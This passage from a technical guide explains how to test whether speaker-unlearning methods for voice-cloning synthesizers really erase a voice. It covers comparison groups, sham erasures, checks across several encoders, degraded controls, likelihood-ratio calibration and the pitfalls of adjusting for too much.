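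| StyleTTS2, teacher-guided, 100 seen speakers | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| StyleTTS2, similarity filter, 1 seen speaker | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Teacher-guided unlearning was highly selective on VoiceBox. When Lee and colleagues rebuilt it on F5-TTS, similarity scores fell by 0.147 for the forget speakers and by nearly as much for speakers the model was supposed to keep. Most of the forget speakers' fall was therefore probably a general loss of cloning ability, although on its own it would have suggested a weak erasure.

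The excess fall can be small even when the forget speakers' voices are gone. The StyleTTS2 filter replaced nearly everybody's prompt, so Anna's voice would have disappeared along with the rest. A test therefore needs both the excess fall, which measures how selective a method is, and the rescaled score, which shows how much resemblance is left.

The subtraction works only if general damage would lower both groups' scores equally. That is doubtful for VoiceBox and F5-TTS, because in both studies the two groups came from different collections. The F5-TTS forget speakers, for example, came from Emilia, the large multilingual collection that the synthesizer was trained on. Before any erasure, F5-TTS already got 3.36% of the words wrong for them and 1.95% for the retained speakers, so the groups were not equally easy.

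General damage may shrink scores in proportion to their distance above the floor rather than by a fixed amount. The negative-gradient model kept 62% of that distance for the retained speakers. At the same rate, the forget speakers' score would have fallen to 0.474, but it fell to 0.402. The extra fall is therefore about 0.07 if the damage is proportional, compared with 0.094 if it is a fixed amount. Either way, less than a third of the forget speakers' total fall of 0.306 was specific to them.

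A better comparison group would come from the same collection. Kim and colleagues chose their forget speakers from readers with between 440 and 4,603 seconds of audio, so other LibriHeavy readers in that range would have been suitable. The tester should also match them to the forget speakers by sex and original similarity score.

A sham erasure provides an even closer comparison. The tester uses the same method to erase someone else, say Carol, from a second copy of the original model, then scores that copy's clones of Anna. Both tests use Anna's own prompts, so differences between people or collections cannot affect the result. Any fall in Anna's score after Carol's erasure is general damage, unless Carol's voice is close to Anna's.

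Two published results come close to a sham treatment. Kim and colleagues gave VoiceBox the same number of extra training steps without the ten forget speakers, and the forget speakers' score fell by only 0.033, so extra training alone can't explain the fall of 0.539. Lee and colleagues trained F5-TTS further on retained speakers only. The forget speakers' score hardly changed, from 0.657 to 0.656, and the retained speakers' fell from 0.678 to 0.654. But this training took 52 hours, compared with 430 for teacher-guided unlearning, so it was a much milder treatment.

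The number of people matters more than the number of clips. If the fall varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 0.10, an average over ten people has a standard error of about 0.03, so an excess fall of 0.018 could easily be due to chance. Kim and colleagues tested the differences between methods for significance, but the test's degrees of freedom (1,188 for the forget speakers) show that they counted each clip separately, although the clips came from only ten people. The teacher-guided result is large enough to remain significant under a stricter test. For smaller effects, the tester should first average each speaker's clips and then compare the speakers.

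### Using more than one encoder

A fall in one encoder's score may be caused by a fault in that encoder, as with the filter that made Resemblyzer treat one speaker as two. The tester should therefore use several encoders and rescale each one's score using that encoder's own floor and ceiling. The table shows how this could work, with invented output scores and published floors and ceilings for three encoders. The published figures come from different kinds of test.

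| Encoder | Floor | Ceiling | Output | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM-TDCNN | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| wavlm-base-plus-sv | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The raw scores of 0.67 and 0.55 are misleading, because the higher one is close to its encoder's floor. After rescaling, two encoders indicate a different voice and one indicates substantial resemblance. The agreement between the first two isn't very convincing, because both are built on WavLM and may share its weaknesses. The disagreement is a reason to look for a filter, a codec trace or some other change that affects only one kind of encoder.

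The encoders should differ in design, training speech and training loss. At least one should not have been used to develop the erasure method or choose its settings. Using a new encoder isn't complete protection, as the Mandarin-English voice converter showed.

### Damage that affects only the forget speakers

Subtracting the retained speakers' fall can't correct for damage that mainly affects forget speakers. The KL method got 47.2% of the words wrong for forget speakers, whose speech it was supposed to put in another voice, and only 5.2% for retained speakers. Its excess fall of 0.288, three times that of the negative gradient, still includes the effect of this damage, even though it looks like fairly selective erasure.

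So the tester has to check word errors and sound quality separately for each group. If they are normal for the forget speakers, as with teacher-guided VoiceBox, damage is unlikely to explain a large fall in similarity. If they are worse, the tester can make a degraded control by taking the original model's clones of Anna, which still have her voice, and damaging them until their word errors and naturalness match those of the altered model's output.

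This kind of damage does not explain the difference in score between the degraded clones and the altered output. Suppose Anna's original clones score 0.65 and the altered output scores 0.20 with 8% of the words wrong. The tester damages the original clones to the same error rate in three ways and gets 0.50, 0.46 and 0.42. On the most cautious reading, damage accounts for the fall from 0.65 to 0.42, and the remaining 0.22 is evidence of a changed voice.

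The test needs several kinds of damage because two kinds that cause the same number of word errors may affect a speaker encoder differently. Added noise and a low-bitrate codec are easy to apply. Small random changes to the original model's weights may be more realistic, because they produce the kinds of mistakes a synthesizer makes.

Nobody has published this control for the KL model, but the VoiceBox study's noisy recordings, which had almost the same word error rate, are a rough substitute. If their score of 0.213 is the ceiling for speech this badly damaged, and the floor stays at 0.09, the KL model's rescaled score is

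(0.179 − 0.09) / (0.213 − 0.09) = 0.72

With the clean ceiling, it was 0.16. The difference shows how much the result depends on whether the ceiling was measured under matching conditions. The new figure doesn't mean that 72% of the voice survived, because the speakers and the damage differed and the noise may also have moved the floor.

### Equal steering in other directions

TruS, which edits activations inside F5-TTS, needs another control because it never edits retained speakers' output. Its excess fall for seen speakers, 0.180, is therefore equal to its whole fall, and the retained speakers' unchanged score can't show how an edit of this size affects a voice in general. A change in tone could also lower similarity while hardly changing word errors, so that result doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' claim that the edits must act on identity.

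As one control, the tester applies Anna's edit to other people, subtracting the same amount along Anna's direction, S, when Beth, for example, is in the prompt. If Anna's score falls by 0.18 and the scores of Beth and other retained speakers fall by 0.15, only about 0.03 of Anna's drop is specific to her.

The random-direction control suggested earlier needs an edit of the right size. Simply putting a random direction R into the TruS formula would make the edit far too small, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given vector. If an activation has 1,024 numbers, the part of it along a random direction is typically only about 1/32 of its length. The control should instead move the activation exactly as far as TruS does:

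X′ = X + α |X · S| R

where α is the steering strength and R has length 1. In the earlier example, with Anna's activation at (4, 7), S at (0, 1) and α at 1.2, TruS moves the activation by 8.4, so the random edit must also move it by 8.4. The tester should repeat this with, say, 20 random directions at the same layers and steps. If TruS lowers the score more than all of them, its direction has a special effect.

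That effect may still not be specific to Anna, because a network may react weakly to changes that never occur in real speech. Beth's TruS direction is a stricter comparison, since real voices vary along it. If moving Anna's activation along Beth's direction lowers Anna's score as much as moving it along her own, TruS disturbs voices in general.

### Calibrating the scores

The tester needs calibration to convert a clip's score into a measure of how strongly that clip supports the claim that the voice has changed. A rescaled average doesn't show this.

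*A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions* (Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer, 2021) explains why a fixed threshold can fail in unfamiliar conditions. A verifier often still scores same-speaker pairs above different-speaker pairs, but both sets of scores shift and change scale, so a threshold chosen under other conditions can produce decisions that are worse than random.

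The solution in forensic work is the likelihood ratio. *Bayesian Strategies for Likelihood Ratio Computation in Forensic Voice Comparison* (2019) gives it as

LR = p(score | same speaker) / p(score | different speakers)

A likelihood ratio of 100 means that the score is 100 times more probable if the two recordings come from the same speaker than if they come from different speakers, and a ratio of 1/100 means it is 100 times less probable. The usual calibration multiplies every score by one constant and adds another, with both chosen to bring the results as close as possible to the logarithm of this ratio on pairs of recordings already known to come from the same speaker or different ones.

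For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the calculation is simple:

log LR = (ceiling − floor) / σ² × (S − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the floor and the ceiling. On clean speech, with the VoiceBox study's reference scores and a standard deviation of about 0.13, a clip that scores 0.179 has a log LR of about −6.6, so that score is around 740 times more probable if the speakers are different. If the clip is as badly damaged as the KL output, the ceiling falls to 0.213 and the same score has a log LR of +0.2. It is then about 1.2 times more probable if the speaker is the same, which is very weak evidence. These figures assume that damage leaves the floor and the standard deviation unchanged, but they show how heavily the result depends on the calibration.

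Calibration also makes it possible to set a threshold according to the cost of mistakes. Ferrer and colleagues give a formula that, when both answers are equally likely beforehand, becomes

threshold = log (cost of wrongly accepting / cost of wrongly rejecting)

In an erasure test, wrongly rejecting a match means missing a voice that has survived. If that error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a clip passes only if its log LR is below log(1/10), or about −2.3. With the clean calibration, this corresponds to a score below about 0.31.

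Forensic scientists have worked out in detail which recordings to use for calibration. In *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021) recommend that each pair in a validation test reproduce the mismatch in the case, with one recording matching the conditions of the disputed recording and the other matching those of the known speaker's recording. If Anna's reference is a clean studio recording and the output comes from a vocoder, the tester should pair clean recordings with vocoder output. Pairing two clean recordings, or two vocoder outputs, would give the wrong distribution of scores.

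They also require the people in the validation recordings to be different from those used to train or calibrate the system, because reusing them makes the results look too good. For the same reason, an erasure method's settings, such as the number of retained speakers that TruS averages, should not be chosen using the speakers it is tested on. Testing TruS on a new group of forget speakers would have given a fairer figure.

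A court case turns on whether the suspect or somebody else spoke, but in an erasure test a machine produced the clip, so the tester has to compare "the synthesizer is copying Anna" with "the synthesizer is copying somebody else". For calibration pairs with known answers, the tester can use the original model's clones of many retained speakers, scoring each clone against genuine recordings of the person in the prompt and of other people. The other people should be similar to the forget speakers in sex, age and language, or the floor will be too low.

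Morrison and colleagues add that a score should reflect how typical a voice is as well as how similar two recordings are, but cosine similarity measures only similarity. An output with a very typical voice may be moderately similar to Anna and to hundreds of other people. The tester can therefore score the output against Anna and against, for example, 100 strangers. If Anna scores 0.17 and the strangers average 0.16, the output is hardly more similar to her than to the average stranger. This comparison also cancels out noise that lowers all the output's scores equally. Ferrer and colleagues describe similar methods for verifiers, but warn that the adjusted scores still need calibration.

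Their own system adapts the calibration to each pair, using the length of the speech and a summary of the recording conditions drawn from the embeddings. It gave better-calibrated results on several collections not used in training, including some very different from the training data. Such a system could help when an erasure test covers many kinds of prompt. But broken synthetic speech may be unlike anything the system has learned to adjust for, so the tester should still check the system on degraded clones.

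Sometimes no suitable recordings exist. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a forensic examiner who lacks the data for a defensible number may state the strength of the evidence in words, as long as the reasoning and uncertainty are clear. But for systems that output numbers, Morrison and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation if the examiner can't obtain validation results from sufficiently similar conditions. For an erasure test, that would mean reporting that the score fell and that the cause is unknown.

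Deciding whether conditions are similar enough takes judgement. Morrison and colleagues want examiners to explain that judgement and confine it to the early stages, to reduce the risk of bias. The developer of an erasure method has an interest in the result, so it would help to fix the reference pairs, encoders and thresholds before scoring any output.

### Adjusting for too much

A common way to handle a nuisance factor is to include it in a regression. The tester might predict each clip's similarity from its naturalness and from whether the model was altered, and treat the effect of the alteration as the change of voice. This works reasonably well if naturalness varies for reasons unrelated to the erasure, but it can mislead if the erasure itself lowered naturalness.

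A regression may not reliably separate the effect of quality from that of the voice if the original and altered clips don't overlap in naturalness. Suppose the original clips all have a naturalness of about 4.3 and a similarity score of 0.65, and the altered clips all have a naturalness of about 3.3 and a similarity score of 0.20. The fall of 0.45 could come entirely from the lower quality or entirely from a change in the voice. The regression would estimate the effect of quality from small differences in naturalness within each group, which may not predict the effect of a whole-point drop.

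Comparing only clips of equal quality can be worse. Suppose an erasure works on 70 clips out of 100. Those 70 have a new voice, sound rough and score 0.10 on average. The other 30 are unaffected, so they sound clean and score 0.65, like the original clones. A tester who compares clean altered clips with clean original clips will see only the 30 failures and conclude that the voice never changed, even though it changed in the other 70. Sorting the altered clips by quality can still help describe them, but it can't separate damage from erasure.

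The degraded control avoids this mistake because the tester deliberately damages the original clips instead of selecting altered clips by their results. It can still overcorrect if an automatic estimate of naturalness rates the new voice lower just because it is a different voice. Swapping the prompts in the original model is a good check for this. In StyleTTS2, naturalness was almost the same after the swap, so the change of voice did not lower it.

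The tester can also remove part of the identity by mistake. Average pitch is one of the main differences between voices, and embeddings capture it well. Suppose the erasure replaced Anna's voice with a much deeper one. If the tester shifted the output to her average pitch before scoring, to make the comparison fairer, the shift would partly reverse the erasure and the score would make it look weaker than it was.

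The same is true of rhythm, if it is part of identity, as Carbonneau and colleagues argue. Using durations from time-aligned transcripts, they found an average distance for vowels of 1.4 between two halves of one speaker's recordings and 15.0 between random speakers. Stretching every sound in the output to match Anna's timing would remove that difference. This would barely affect most encoders' embeddings, but a rhythm measure or a listener who knows the voice might detect it.

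Ferrer and colleagues distinguish conditions that carry information about the speaker, such as sex and mother tongue, from those that don't, such as the recording device, the noise level and the language being spoken. A tester should adjust only for the second kind.

Pitch and rhythm belong partly to both groups. Anna's usual pitch is part of her voice, but the extra height when she is angry comes from her mood. Adjusting the finished audio can't separate the two. It is better to control mood beforehand, by using calm prompts and calm reference recordings for everyone, and leave the output's pitch and timing unchanged. If the tester does adjust the audio, comparing the adjusted and unadjusted scores will show how much the conclusion depends on the adjustment.

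### What each result allows

The listening test comes last because it is expensive and some results make it unnecessary. If half the words in the generated speech are wrong, or the model no longer reproduces any of the voices it was meant to keep, the method has already failed. Otherwise, the tester should run the listening test, including real and degraded pairs for comparison.

In the table, "near the floor" means a rescaled score close to 0 on a floor that the tester measured in matching conditions.

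| Forget speakers' similarity | Other results | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Near the floor on several encoders | Retained speakers unchanged, speech normal, listeners hear somebody else | The voice was erased for the speakers and conditions in the test |
| Near the floor on several encoders | Speech normal, but listeners still hear the same person | The erasure failed, whatever the scores |
| Near the floor on one encoder only | Other encoders still near the ceiling | The encoder may be reacting to a filter or trace, so erasure is unproven |
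| Much lower | Speech damaged, degraded original clones score just as low | Damage can explain the fall, and the test can't tell whether the voice changed |
| Much lower | Speech damaged, degraded original clones score clearly higher | The voice probably changed, but the method also harms the speech |
| Much lower | Retained speakers fell just as far | The synthesizer lost its general ability to clone, so the erasure isn't selective |
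| Partly lower | Speech normal, equal steering in other directions has less effect | The method weakens this particular voice, but some resemblance probably remains |
| Partly lower | Equal steering in other directions has the same effect | The fall comes from disturbing the network and is no evidence of erasure |
| Well below the floor | Speech worse than normal | Damage has probably lowered the score, so it is not evidence of more thorough erasure |
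| Low | Genuine recordings of the person score just as low in the same conditions | The encoder can't recognise this person here, so the test needs better material |
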